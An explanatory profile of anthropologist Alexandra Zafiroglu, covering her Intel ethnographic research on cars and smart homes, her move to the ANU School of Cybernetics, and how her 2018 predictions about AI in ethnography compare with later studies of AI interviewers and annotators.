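# Alexandra Zafiroglu: from Intel anthropologist to professor at the ANU School of Cybernetics

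## Who is Alexandra Zafiroglu, and what posts has she held?

Alexandra Zafiroglu is a cultural anthropologist who worked for about 15 years at the American chip maker Intel. In 2019 she moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she became a professor of cybernetics. At Intel she studied how people live in their homes and use their cars, and helped the company work out what technology to build for them. At the ANU she joined a group that wanted to found a new discipline for managing AI systems once they are in use. She has taken part in two attempts to give social scientists a role in shaping technology, one at a company and one at a university.

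Her method is ethnography, the study of how people live by visiting, observing and interviewing them in their own settings. A questionnaire might tell a company how many people watch television on a tablet, but an ethnographer may also learn that some of them watch in the bathroom because it is the one room where their family leaves them alone. Zafiroglu gave this example from her own work to the news site Technical.ly (2015).

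Much of her research has been on cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense the physical world and act on it. These systems range in complexity from smart homes that read a room's temperature and switch on the heating to self-driving cars. Many rely on the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of everyday objects with sensors and network connections.

Cybernetics is the study of how systems of people, machines and environments steer themselves through feedback. In a heated room, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setting, the boiler responds, and the sensor measures again. A cyberneticist would also count the person who finds the room stuffy and opens a window as part of the system, since that changes what the boiler does next. The ANU School of Cybernetics traces the word to the Greek *kybernetes*, a pilot or steersman, and treats the field as an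 approach to the relationships between people, technology and environment.

### Anthropology at Intel

Zafiroglu took her first degree at the University of Delaware. She told Technical.ly that she had once wanted to be an archaeologist, but decided that she was not much good at digging and that living people were more interesting than dead ones. She completed her PhD in cultural anthropology at Brown University in 2004 and went straight to Intel in Oregon. Her biographies from the ANU and her professional association do not give her thesis topic.

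Intel already had anthropologists by then. Genevieve Bell, an Australian with a doctorate in the subject from Stanford, had joined in 1998 and later directed the company's Interaction and Experience Research laboratory (IXR), which studied how people use technology. Intel wanted anthropologists because of how a chip company plans. It can start from what the next generation of silicon will be able to do and look for uses, or start from what people need and work back to the hardware. The Computer History Museum's *Genevieve Bell* credits her with moving Intel towards the second approach, with a team of social scientists, interaction designers, human factors engineers and computer scientists.

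By February 2014 that team had about 100 researchers, according to Marshall University's summary of a New York Times article. Diane Bryant, who ran Intel's data centre group, told the newspaper that Bell's team had changed how the company thought. She said it took a different set of skills to "sense the market and identify the emerging signals" that would matter to the products' eventual users.

A year later, Zafiroglu made a similar commercial case, telling Technical.ly that companies had found their products sold better when they started from people's experience and not from the technology alone. She also said that, according to the engineer she worked with most, engineers like to solve the problem in front of them, while anthropologists like to come up with problems the engineers have not thought of. Zafiroglu agreed that she preferred to stay with the problem while her colleagues wanted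 to get to the solution.

All of this testimony comes from people who did the work or paid for it. It explains well enough why Intel hired anthropologists, but it is weak evidence that hiring them helped the company.

Zafiroglu began at Intel as a research scientist. Her ANU School of Cybernetics profile, *Alex Zafiroglu*, lists 15 years at Intel in the Advanced Research, Digital Home and Internet of Things divisions. *Conference Chairs*, a 2020 page of biographies from the Ethnographic Praxis in Industry Conference (EPIC), lists People and Practices instead of Advanced Research, and a later EPIC biography adds Client Computing. None of these sources gives dates for her moves between divisions.

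In 2015 Zafiroglu was a user experience architect at Intel and its lead researcher for smart-home experiences, working out what domestic life would be like three to five years ahead. In 2016 Intel appointed her Principal Engineer in Social Science in its Internet of Things division, though she had trained as an anthropologist. Biographies from the ANU and EPIC both describe her as Intel's "foremost domain expert and research practitioner in homes and home life". The wording is identical, so it probably came from one source and should count as a single piece of praise.

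The profile also lists her as co-inventor on 11 patents. This is more informative than the praise, because the inventors named on a patent are the people who contributed to the idea itself. At least some of her work therefore went beyond reporting on how people live to proposing things to build, though the patents don't show that Intel ever sold any of them.

The records of Zafiroglu's posts do not make clear how closely she worked with Bell's laboratory, IXR. Her biographies do not list it. "Advanced Research" could include time there, but the ANU does not explain the label. The two anthropologists were colleagues at Intel from 2004 until Bell left for Canberra in 2017, and both studied what people would want from computers, but this does not establish that Bell managed Zafiroglu.

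### The 3A Institute and the move to Canberra

Bell went to the ANU to lead a new Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, soon known as the 3A Institute. Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan* reported that the university founded it with Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It opened in September 2017. Microsoft, which supported the institute, reasoned that the spread of AI would need its own applied science, just as the spread of computers had produced computer science.

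The three words in the name stood for three groups of questions, which the ANU School of Cybernetics still publishes:

- Autonomy covers whether a system should act by itself at all, and how far. Making a car brake in time is an engineering problem, but whether it should drive itself in a given place is also a matter for regulators and the public.
- Agency concerns how much a system may decide without a person, whether it may change its own behaviour as it learns, and who can override it.
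- Assurance is about safety and law, especially when people design a system in one country and use it in another.

The institute later added interfaces, indicators and intent. Intent covers why a system exists, whom it serves, and what power its commissioners and designers have over the people who live with it. These concerns closely fit the work of an anthropologist of homes and cars. In her 2020 biography, Zafiroglu listed her interests as the relationship between humans and machine sensing, and the role of social scientists in ethics, accountability and data rights when companies use cyber-physical systems.

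Zafiroglu was still publishing from Intel in 2018, when her paper in the EPIC proceedings, on how machine sensing would affect ethnography, mentioned the institute. The best evidence for when she moved is ANU's record of her ANU Futures Scheme award, which ran from 10 July 2019 to 10 July 2023. The scheme aims to bring leading researchers to the university from elsewhere. ANU says it does this mainly through "attractive start-up packages", meaning money and support to start a research programme.

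Brendan Traw, a systems architect who spent 25 years at Intel, also moved to Canberra and is a professor at the School of Cybernetics. Bell may have recruited her former Intel colleagues, but Zafiroglu's biographies do not give her reasons for moving or name anyone who approached her.

In 2021 the 3A Institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics. The institute had been an experimental body alongside the university's established teaching and research programmes, and the change brought its work into the university's ordinary structure. The School was the first new school at the ANU in nearly half a century, according to its application pack. It took over the Master of Applied Cybernetics, which the institute had piloted. ANU describes the School's programmes as an extension of computer science and engineering that draws on design ethnography, philosophy, history and business strategy, among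 other subjects.

Sources differ on when the School began. ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) dates it to 2020, and OpenGov Asia gives 29 November 2022 as the official launch. The best-supported year is 2021, which appears in the School's own history of the institute and is when Bell became the School's first director. She held that post until 2023 and became Vice-Chancellor of the university in 2024. Katherine Daniell, who had been with the group since the institute's early days, succeeded her as director on 25 March 2024, according to ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024).

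### Leading EPIC in 2020

After leaving industry, Zafiroglu kept up her ties with ethnographers who worked there. In 2020 she chaired the annual EPIC conference with Tania Lewis, a professor of media and communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. The conference was based in Melbourne and ran online from 19 to 24 October, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the organisers, it had participants in 37 countries, and nearly 250 people worked on it, including committee members, speakers and student volunteers.

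The theme was scale, and EPIC asked what research based on knowing a few people well could offer organisations that wanted everything bigger and faster. The proceedings, EPIC (2020), include sessions on scaling ethnography and on "post-human scale", where the papers dealt with software and search algorithms. Independent committees chose the papers by anonymous peer review, so the programme does not directly reflect the chairs' opinions. The new affiliation was still evident in the participants, who included four student volunteers from the ANU and the speaker Lorenn Ruster, then a master's student in applied cybernetics there.

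Zafiroglu later joined EPIC's board and served as its secretary. She is not on the board list in the 2020 proceedings, so she must have taken up that post afterwards.

### Titles and leadership posts at the ANU

In 2020 she was Professor of Cybernetics at the 3A Institute. After the institute became a school, EPIC described her as Professor and Deputy Director of the School of Cybernetics and convenor of its Higher Degree by Research programme, which trains PhD students. Daniell ran the master's degree from 2019 to 2022, so Zafiroglu's role in the School's teaching was mainly in research training.

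Zafiroglu was most probably deputy director in the School's first years, under Bell, but the exact dates are unknown. The ANU School of Cybernetics lists Andrew Meares as deputy director for 2023 and 2024, and an ANU job notice that was online in August 2026 names Matthew Holt. Zafiroglu's term may have overlapped with Meares's, as a school can have more than one deputy. An EPIC page still gave her the title in November 2025, but it also described a talk at the 2022 conference as recent, so it had probably not been updated for some time.

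The research programme she convened produced its first two PhD graduates at the start of 2026. Ruster, who had begun her doctorate in 2021, wrote on responsible AI practices in entrepreneurial organisations. Ned Cooper wrote on participation in machine learning research and development, a subject on which he and Zafiroglu have published together. By September 2026 Zafiroglu was not on the School's list of 17 research supervisors. The list includes some supervisors who have no room for new students, so having no room herself would not explain her absence.

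Her title had also changed by August 2026, when her ANU School of Cybernetics profile listed her as a Distinguished Honorary Professor. The School evidently updated the title without revising the rest of the profile. The text still describes her as a Fellow of the Futures Scheme, although her award ended in July 2023, and its list of current activities includes crocheting desk-sized "co-workers" to keep her team company while they worked from home in 2020. The profile is therefore good evidence of her present position but not of what she does now.

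The change therefore came between her time as deputy director and August 2026. The Futures award ended in July 2023, within that period, but the university's record of the award does not link its end to the change. Neither that record nor the profile gives a date or reason for the honorary title.

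## What did her research at Intel study, and what came of it?

Most of Zafiroglu's published research at Intel was about homes and cars. A database page of her computer science papers, *Alexandra Zafiroglu*, begins with a 2007 paper on "digital homes on wheels" and a 2009 paper called *Teaching Intel to love the television*. Between about 2010 and 2018, she and her colleagues ran five projects that they have described in more detail. They first studied what cars mean to their owners, then what a smart home should do and what information householders would not want it to have.

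Much of the public detail on the last four projects comes from *Scale, Nuance, and New Expectations in Ethnographic Observation and Sensemaking* (2018), the paper on machine sensing that Zafiroglu wrote with the Intel design researcher Yen-ning Chang. As a first-hand account, it is a good source for what the teams did but a weaker one for how much their work helped Intel.

### Emptying cars onto a tarp

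In the Car Turn Outs project, researchers spread a tarp beside a car and asked the driver to unpack the car and explain the contents. They inventoried everything, including things the driver had forgotten were there. *(C)archeology* (Zafiroglu, Bell and Healey, 2011), a two-page conference poster, started from simple questions about what a car is and what it means to own, use or care for one.

The project was the first exploratory ethnographic research on cars by IXR, Bell's laboratory, so Zafiroglu worked on at least one of the laboratory's projects. She and Bell also did fieldwork together. Bell's article *Unpacking Cars* (2011) begins with the two of them arriving for a trip to Singapore and Malaysia.

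As a chip company, Intel had a practical reason to study car interiors. Experientia's *Unpacking cars*, a blog post about the article, quotes Bell as saying that "cars are a contested space when it comes to new technology". People were still working out what to bring into a car, what to leave there and what to install. Bell thought this depended on the law, the length of the commute, guilt, fear of crime and where people parked. For instance, a driver who worries about break-ins may prefer a phone she can take with her to an expensive dashboard screen.

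The researchers used the items taken out of the cars to learn about activities, routines and relationships that depended on the car or went on around it. In an invented example, a neighbour's child seat could lead to a conversation about who drives whose children to school, which a question about driving would probably not have brought up. The work was exploratory and left the researchers with further questions about life with cars.

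It also led them to archaeology, the subject Zafiroglu had first wanted to study. Archaeologists work out how people lived from the things they left behind, and the contents of a car can be studied in the same way. Zafiroglu and colleagues drew on post-processual archaeology, a movement that began around 1980 and opposed treating objects as plain records of behaviour. Its followers held that an object's meaning depends on its setting and on the people who used it, and that archaeologists bring their own assumptions to interpreting it. A bottle of water under a car seat could be rubbish or an emergency supply, but unlike archaeologists at a dig, the researchers could ask the owner which it was.

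### A month of driving in Brazil, China and Germany

The researchers applied these ideas in a much larger project, Local Experiences of Automobility (LEAM), which began in 2010. Intel expected sensors and computers to transform cars and roads over the following decade, and wanted to be ready to design for them. The team again asked the broad question of what a car is, because they were looking for uses of technology that nobody had yet proposed.

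Zafiroglu almost certainly led LEAM. She and Chang write that one of them did, and she was the first author of a 2012 paper on its methods. The team included anthropologists, a psychologist, an electrical engineer and computer scientists, who argued for months about which of their data to trust.

The researchers did several rounds of research in seven countries, and used their fullest method with car owners in two cities in each of Brazil, China and Germany. That method began with a visit that included a three-hour interview, an inventory of the car and a ride with the driver. They also fitted a GPS unit and sensors to the car, and put tracking software on the driver's phone.

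For the next 30 days the equipment recorded where the car went, along with the noise, light, temperature and acceleration inside it. The software logged how the driver used the phone before, during and after each drive. Participants also made video diaries. The researchers then plotted the GPS and phone data on Google Maps. About six to eight weeks after the first visit, they returned to go through the maps with the driver.

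The team called people's own accounts of their drives "Remembered Drives" and the equipment's logs "Recorded Drives". Neither was enough by itself, because people tend not to mention habits they take for granted, such as how they handle a phone on the way to work, and a line on a map doesn't show why they made the journey. The second visit let the researchers check each kind of evidence against the other.

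On one such visit, in Brazil, the researchers learned that they had seriously misread a participant's data. Her data for a Friday night showed a phone call and a car moving very slowly on a meandering route through a neighbourhood. The researchers had seen similar patterns in Germany and elsewhere in Brazil, and took this one to mean that she had trouble parking. They told her it looked like a rather dull evening spent looking for a space.

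She told them the call was from a friend warning her about an *arrastão*, in which a group of criminals moves through an area robbing everyone they meet. She had heard gunshots in the distance. She had spent twenty frantic minutes driving slowly out of the neighbourhood, hoping they would not rob her too.

The equipment had correctly recorded the call, the speed and the route, but the researchers had misread them. The same mistake could matter in a product, since software trained to recognise a search for parking might have offered this driver a space on a street she was desperate to leave. Her explanation depends on her memory of an evening some weeks earlier, but people are unlikely to misremember gunfire.

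The example also suggests a weakness in LEAM's method. Zafiroglu and Chang say they almost missed the story, and they learned of it only because somebody suggested the wrong interpretation to the one person who could correct it. Each second visit had to cover a month of driving, so the team may well have left other misreadings uncorrected.

LEAM produced more than 300 use cases (descriptions of things a person might do with a system) covering in-car information and entertainment, driver assistance and partly self-driving cars. Zafiroglu and Chang also credit the project with more than 40 awarded patents, several internal prototypes and projects with car manufacturers. They considered it notable for tying open-ended research on people's lives directly to defining products.

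The 40 patents belong to the project as a whole. Zafiroglu's own total, from all her work, is 11, and some of those may be among the 40. The patents suggest that the fieldwork had an effect inside Intel. It is less clear whether it influenced any cars, because Zafiroglu and Chang do not name a car or product that used the team's ideas.

### What is a smart home for?

By 2014 Zafiroglu was working on homes again. Intel's strategists thought that people would first buy smart-home equipment for security, and that the company could then sell them automatic locks, lighting, heating and air conditioning. The aim of a project called Smart Home Economics was to find out what else householders would value.

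The researchers studied how people come to live where they do, and how they buy or rent, furnish and maintain their homes. On a smaller scale, they studied which daily chores people considered normal and necessary, and how they got them done.

They visited eight households in greater Shanghai and eight in greater Atlanta, and began with three hours of interviews in each. The participants then answered follow-up questions written specially for them, using a phone app to send in pictures and videos. A week after the first visit, the researchers went back to discuss the answers.

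The researchers also interviewed people whose jobs involve other people's homes, including estate agents, property managers, home inspectors, security guards, architects and installers of alarms and automation systems. The interviews covered their skills, changes in their markets and how digital technology was affecting their work. A home inspector, for example, has seen many houses, so these interviews partly made up for the small number of households in the study.

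The main result was a criticism of the products already on sale, which Zafiroglu and Chang described as "chasing the tail end of the 20th century". They argued that machines had already taken over most of the work of running a home during the previous two centuries. Companies were now adding electronics to the same machines, turning the vacuum cleaner into a robot, connecting the washing machine to the internet and letting people control the lights from afar. A message that the washing machine has finished saves a walk down the hall, which is far less than the hours of hard work the machine saved when it replaced the washtub.

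To explain this history to their colleagues, the researchers used the sociologist Elizabeth Shove's definition of convenience, from her 2003 book on how standards of comfort and cleanliness come to seem normal. The criticism rests largely on the history of household appliances, so the sample size matters less than it would for a sales forecast. Sixteen households are too few to estimate how many people would buy a connected washing machine.

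The criticism goes too far when applied to automating housework in general, though it is stronger against connecting old appliances to the internet. A washing machine doesn't sort or fold the clothes, and somebody still has to cook dinner and clean the bathroom. A robot that did these jobs would save a lot of work.

Zafiroglu and Chang proposed designing instead for the conditions in which people would keep house in the 21st century, when the environment, politics, society and the economy would be very different. They also wanted Intel to treat the home as part of a wider network of services and people. Their proposal is much vaguer than their criticism, and they give no example of a product that would meet it.

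### Privacy in a glass house

The team followed Smart Home Economics with Smart Home Information Flow Technologies (SHIFT), an ethnographic project on how householders expected and preferred to share information about their daily housekeeping with others.

Zafiroglu presented some of the thinking behind SHIFT at the 2016 EPIC conference in a PechaKucha, a short talk in which the speaker usually shows 20 slides for 20 seconds each. Her co-authors were Heather Patterson, a senior researcher at Intel Labs, and Faith McCreary, a principal engineer in the Internet of Things group.

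In *Living Comfortably In Glass Houses* (2016), Zafiroglu, Patterson and McCreary compared a home full of sensors to a house with glass walls. People have always had simple ways to hide what they do at home, but these stop working when the house keeps a record. Drawing the curtains, for example, does not prevent an electricity meter from recording when the family gets up. The authors expected that householders would have to set new boundaries on information about their lives, and considered this a burden.

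They asked who people imagined would be looking into their homes, and what they feared these observers might see. They noted that people can be sensitive even about activities they themselves call normal. They also assumed that private information would sometimes get out, so designers have to limit what a home reveals and make sure that a leak does no permanent damage.

The talk posed these as open questions, but its authors also did research on the answers. Zafiroglu and Patterson sorted household information into four kinds, according to how far people would let it travel:

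- Secret information was for a select few.
- Shared information could go to particular people who needed it, for example to provide a service.
- Traded information could go to others in return for a benefit.
- Tattled information was what people feared would harm them if it got out.

A fact could change from one kind to another depending on who received it. A family might be happy to tell its insurer something it would hate the neighbours to know.

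With McCreary, they then asked 264 people to make phone videos about things they would be nervous about their home repeating. Much of what they kept secret was about housework, apparently because an untidy house might make them look disorganised. Keeping cameras out of the bathroom would therefore have left many of their worries unaddressed. Participants still thought 72% of what outsiders might learn about their home lives was acceptable to share, compared with only 18% for workplaces and other buildings. The researchers suggested that people feel they own information about their homes, whereas at work they may be punished for what the information shows or have no right to share it.

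Smart Home Economics and SHIFT contributed to a "usage roadmap", Intel's plan for what its smart-home technology should let people do. Zafiroglu and Chang, who did the research, write that business and technology teams relied on the roadmap extensively when defining new products. They do not support this claim with a named product or a comment from anyone on those teams.

### Homes that smell, see, touch, hear and taste

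The 2016 talk was about how people could live comfortably with sensors, on the assumption that homes would fill up with them. Two years later, Zafiroglu and Chang wanted to test part of that assumption. In conversation, engineers and computer scientists at Intel often took it for granted that future smart homes would have constant sensing, usually through cameras and microphones. Zafiroglu and Chang found these conversations both alarming and fascinating, and wanted evidence on whether constant sensing was necessary and whether anyone wanted it.

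They finished their Home Instrumentation and Sensing Study (HISS) in mid-2018. It was meant to revise the usage roadmap for a home where people lived with AI as a kind of new roommate. They recruited 101 householders in the United States, who took part through an ethnography app on their phones. The questions did not mention artificial intelligence, computer vision or machine learning, or use the words "smart home".

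Two assignments dealt with the homes people already had. Participants used video and text to describe the three areas where they spent the most time awake. They then imagined winning a complete home makeover with an unlimited budget, and explained which two changes they would make and how these would affect their lives.

Next, Zafiroglu and Chang told the participants to imagine that the prize came with a free upgrade that let their home sense everything in every room at all times, but with only one sense. In the first of five assignments, it was a "smell-o-matic" home. In the other four, it could see, touch, hear or taste.

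For each version, the participants first described how they used that sense themselves. Someone might come through the door, smell cooking and know that dinner would be kimchi stew. The participants then acted out life in the imaginary home on video, and wrote three more scenarios in which the home sensed something, drew a conclusion and acted on it. If all 101 people completed every assignment, they wrote about 1,500 of these scenarios. Zafiroglu and Chang also asked for a situation in which sensing would be unwelcome. The researchers spent their evenings, weekends and holidays checking the answers and asking people to clarify or redo them.

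Taking the senses one at a time let the researchers separate what people wanted a home to detect from how it did so. A camera could detect that dinner was burning, but so could a smoke sensor, and a householder might accept the sensor but refuse the camera. A general question about smart homes would more likely have produced opinions about products people had already seen in shops.

The playful design also had a drawback, because participants did not have to pay for the imaginary upgrade, repair it or live with its mistakes. The question about unwelcome sensing partly corrected for this, but people may be more relaxed about an invented house that listens to them than about a real one. HISS was therefore better suited to collecting ideas and objections than to predicting what people would buy or put up with.

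In 2018 Zafiroglu and Chang were working with product teams to apply the results to prototypes and products for AI in the home. They planned a similar study of factories, which they named the Manufacturing Instrumentation and Sensing Study so that MISS would follow HISS. They were also writing a conference paper on HISS and its findings. *Alexandra Zafiroglu*, which lists publications up to 2024, doesn't include such a paper, but it also omits the Car Turn Outs poster and her EPIC papers, so the findings may have been published elsewhere.

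## How did she expect AI to change ethnography?

In the 2018 paper that describes most of these projects, Zafiroglu and Chang mainly asked what technology companies would expect of their ethnographers over the next 20 to 25 years, as machines got better at collecting and analysing data about people. They thought AI would help ethnographers notice more and would take over much of the labour of running a study. But they argued that it would never, by itself, uncover what people's experiences mean to them.

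The time span began as a joke based on a survey in which machine learning experts had predicted that AI would produce a hit pop song in about 11 years and a bestselling book in 33. Zafiroglu and Chang placed an ethnographer's work somewhere between the two. They promised to discuss only changes in their own work, and not sentient robots that take people's jobs, enslave them or murder them.

### Two stories about innovation

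Zafiroglu and Chang thought people in the technology industry told themselves two stories about where new products come from. In the older story, researchers visit people, find needs that no product meets, use social theory to interpret those needs, and tell designers what the findings mean for their designs.

The newer story starts from patterns that are visible only in large amounts of data. A company installs sensors widely, and its data scientists use the readings to build models that let machines interpret their surroundings and act. People supply the data, often unknowingly, and then live with what the machines do. To make a better oven, a company in the first story would watch families cook, while a company in the second would collect temperature logs from a million kitchens.

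The authors admitted that both stories were caricatures, since real teams mix the two approaches. But the second approach was becoming more common at Intel. In August 2018, an executive said at a company event that the world had produced 90% of its data in the previous two years, and that businesses were getting real value from only about 1% of it.

Ethnographers had less prestige. Colleagues called their work fluffy and anecdotal, and salespeople presented them to customers as an appetiser before the serious talk about technology. Although they had doctorates, one colleague explained to them that research requires a hypothesis to test.

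### Three disputes over evidence

The LEAM team, which recorded a month of people's driving, included both kinds of researcher. Its members first disagreed about whether to look for problems or solve them, and an engineer complained that the anthropologists were giving her too many problems.

She preferred to start from the fact that sensors and electronics made up 40% of the cost of a car's materials, rather than by asking what a car is. If the sensors were good enough to prevent every collision, the car could be fragile, with no airbags, crash frame or bumper. To cope, the team announced at the start of each activity whether it was looking for problems or solutions, and it ranked the problems.

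The second dispute began when a computer scientist on the team, who specialised in machine learning, read an interview in which a car owner contradicted himself about how he used his car. "This guy can't be trusted!" the computer scientist said, and he wanted to throw the data out. By the standards of his field he had a point, because he could not build a predictive model on inconsistent records. The ethnographers thought the contradictions called for a different kind of analysis. A man who says he hardly ever drives, and later complains about parking at work, may be describing the life he would like to have. The ethnographers could not persuade their colleague, and he left the team.

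The hardest dispute was over ground truth, the data that engineers take as the correct record of what happened and use to train or check a model. The team's electrical engineer was delighted that the sensors would provide it, and thought the data could even show when participants were lying about their phones. The ethnographers had never considered this a goal, because they were interested in the several truths people can live with at once. The two sides never fully agreed.

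One driver in China had a phone log that showed him using the camera at fairly high speed on his way to work. When the researchers asked about it, he said he had only been putting the phone into a dashboard holder, and that he sometimes pressed the camera button on its side by accident.

The engineers and computer scientists considered the record faulty. It correctly showed that he had handled the phone, but the software had labelled this as photography, so they could not use it to train a model. The ethnographers saw nothing wrong with the record, because it had helped them discover a small habit he would not have thought to mention.

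The engineers had a good case on the narrower question of whether the phone was in his hand. That question has one right answer, and a sensor is a more reliable source for it than his memory. His explanation is not conclusive either, since few people would happily admit to taking pictures while driving. The photographs might have settled the matter, but Zafiroglu and Chang do not mention looking at them.

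### Machines that go back over the recordings

To work out what AI would change, Zafiroglu and Chang imagined rerunning three of their projects with more machine sensing. They imagined a low level of sensing for Smart Home Economics, a medium level for LEAM and a high level for HISS, the study of imaginary sensing homes.

At the low level, software would analyse recordings after fieldwork, once the team was back in the office. It could pick out objects the researchers had overlooked or sounds they had stopped hearing, such as a grandmother's tai chi music in the courtyard. It could flag moments when an English speaker and a Mandarin speaker had misunderstood each other. It could also compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours', which would help answer colleagues who dismissed a small sample as anecdotal.

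Zafiroglu and her co-authors expected employers to demand more findings from the same amount of fieldwork. Ethnographers would have to understand AI software well enough to dispute its conclusions. They would also have to explain to a family that a video of its living room might help train a machine, and that new software might process the video years later.

By 2026, machines were already good at the simpler parts of this work. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compares five people with GPT-5.4, a large language model, at sorting 903 answers from a survey of European PhD students into categories drawn from the answers. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the model's agreement with the people was 0.61, close to the people's 0.68 with each other. The model's agreement with the people fell to 0.54 for broader themes. Survey answers are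 much easier to analyze than hours of video from somebody's home, though.

### A machine that suggests the next question

At the medium level, the software would work during the visit. Zafiroglu and Chang imagined it reporting that 83.5% of the things in a car belonged to Fernando, although Ana Luisa was its main driver, and suggesting that the researchers ask why. In Brazil, it might have checked the driver's route against police reports and warned the team about the robbers before the second interview.

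They thought this would make interviews more exhausting, because the ethnographer would have another stream of information to handle while listening. They therefore expected the work to need more training and experience, and rejected the idea that companies could use smart equipment to replace ethnographers with "cheap interns".

Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026), in *The Interviewer's Perspective*, tested a similar assistant on 18 people with interviewing experience. In simulated video interviews, participants asked an average of 5.83 follow-up questions unaided, 9.83 with one version of the assistant and 8.72 with another. They did not report significantly more mental effort when using it.

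This is some evidence against the prediction about exhaustion, but the interviews averaged less than 14 minutes, whereas a first visit in LEAM included three hours of interviewing. The participants also found good suggestions more distracting than bad ones. They could ignore a bad one at once, but had to weigh a good one against their own idea while somebody was talking to them. One participant wondered why he was interviewing at all if the AI was better at it.

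### Machines that run the study

The high level assumed that homes like the imaginary ones in HISS really existed. An ethnographer would enter the goals, budget and deadline, and AI would propose several research plans. It would then use data from people's homes to find suitable participants, invite them, arrange their consent and check their answers. It would ask its own follow-up questions and call in the ethnographer only if it couldn't get an adequate reply. Zafiroglu and Chang thought this could easily save 100 hours on a project the size of HISS.

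They also imagined experiments in which participants could tell their homes what they wanted and see whether the homes could do it. Participants in HISS had only acted out life in a sensing home. The researchers would study the failures and negotiations as well as the successes.

Within eight years, AI was running interviews on a far larger scale than HISS, which had 101 participants. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week of December 2025. Claude asked set questions and its own follow-ups, then later sorted the answers and picked out quotations for a small team of researchers.

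Anthropic's respondents were all Claude users who chose to take part, so even 80,000 of them do not represent the public. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive.

Companies have also begun to combine recruitment with interviewing. Listen Labs, for example, runs a platform that finds participants and conducts AI-led interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) recruited 450 people through it to test five AI interviewers, which based each question on the previous answer and could decide when to end the interview.

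Conducting many interviews is of little use if the answers are poor. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to typed interviews with either an AI or a person. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, giving the AI's interviews 3.6 and the human interviewers' 3.8. This difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of those interviewed by a person did.

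The AI was a small model that the researchers ran on their own equipment, so larger ones may do better. But the interviews were typed, so the human interviewers lost the help of tone of voice and personal contact. These interviewers had some training but were not experts, much like the research assistants who conduct interviews for large studies. Guven and colleagues do not think their results show that AI can replace an expert, but the results do suggest that it can do much of the work a company might otherwise give to its interns.

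In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 37.9% of 66 participants leaned towards a human interviewer, 19.7% leaned towards an AI and the rest chose the midpoint. Some felt less judged by the AI, but others complained of generic or repetitive questions.

Zafiroglu and Chang were largely right about which research tasks machines would take on, but they expected the most advanced work to happen in homes full of sensors. The AI interviewers needed only a chat window or a microphone. Zafiroglu and Chang gave no dates for their three levels but were looking ahead to about 2040, and AI was interviewing people on this scale by 2025.

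### Can a machine tell a wink from a twitch?

Their central claim was about meaning, and their main example came from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In 1973 he described two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. Geertz wanted ethnographers to write "thick description", which interprets an action in its setting, whereas a thin description would only report that an eyelid moved.

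Zafiroglu and Chang accepted that a camera system might learn to tell a wink from a blink with enough training examples. But they thought it would still not explain why a boy winked, or whether his intent was playful or nasty. They also argued that ethnographers had never set out to test hypotheses and discover laws of behaviour. More accurate measurements of behaviour would therefore help ethnographers, but could not produce the meanings they were looking for.

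This was a reasonable view of the machines of the time. Four years later, in *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) trained a neural network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict the emoji reaction that went with each one. It was right 51% of the time, the same as the people who played against it. They thought it unfeasible for a machine to write thick description, and suggested using the network's mistakes to find ambiguous exchanges for a person to interpret.

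Language models have made the claim harder to defend. In the position paper *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that these models can at least partly automate thick description, because they can handle words and context where older systems relied on numbers. They don't test this argument, and they warn that such systems would have to preserve context and allow for more than one interpretation.

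LEAM provides a better objection. By talking to the drivers, the ethnographers found out what the puzzling records from Brazil and China meant, and a language model can also ask questions. An ethnographer sitting beside an unpacked car may know much better what to ask about, but machines could reduce that advantage in skill and access.

Language models have had mixed results in tests of interpretation. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for features of rituals in 567 ethnographic excerpts. Missed features and false alarms both lowered a model's score, and a perfect score was 1. The best model averaged only 0.41 on the main set of 115 features. The best models scored above 0.60 on features the texts described openly, such as dancing, but below 0.30 on features that required interpretation, such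 as psychological discomfort.

These results support Zafiroglu and Chang, but they come from 2025 models that newer ones have surpassed, and the researchers marked most answers against a single expert's judgement.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) did not assume that human answers were correct. Three people and five models labelled 2,560 messages from educators on an AI platform, choosing from 72 labels. The models agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with one another, which researchers would usually count against the models. An education expert then compared sets of labels without knowing who or what had produced them. When the expert clearly preferred one set in a comparison between a person and a model, it was the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%.

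The expert consistently favoured the models on 12 labels and the people on 15, which depended on recognising a teaching purpose that the message did not state. This is only one expert's opinion on one kind of text, but the models were weakest roughly where Zafiroglu and Chang would have expected. Their claim is still a good warning against treating a behavioural record as an explanation, though it was too confident as a prediction of what machines could ever work out.

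### The ethnographer's duty inside a company

Zafiroglu and Chang also worried about power. They mentioned toilet paper dispensers at Beijing's Temple of Heaven that used facial recognition to limit each visitor to nine sheets every 15 minutes. A company that can recognise people and act on what it infers about them can control quite small parts of their lives, and those people may have no idea how it makes its decisions.

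The authors wanted ethnographers to press their employers on ethics, accountability and data rights. They also proposed treating the people who live with these systems as experts, along with the engineers who build them. Someone who has lived in a smart home for a year knows how to train it, work around it and sometimes trick it. Ethnographers would explain each group's concerns to the other, and would need to reach more senior people in the company than they had before.

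They predicted that ethnographers would gain equal standing with data scientists at accountable companies, which expect to be able to explain their products to the people they affect. Ethnographers at other companies would have to fight to change them or be "reduced to apologists for controversial exercises of power".

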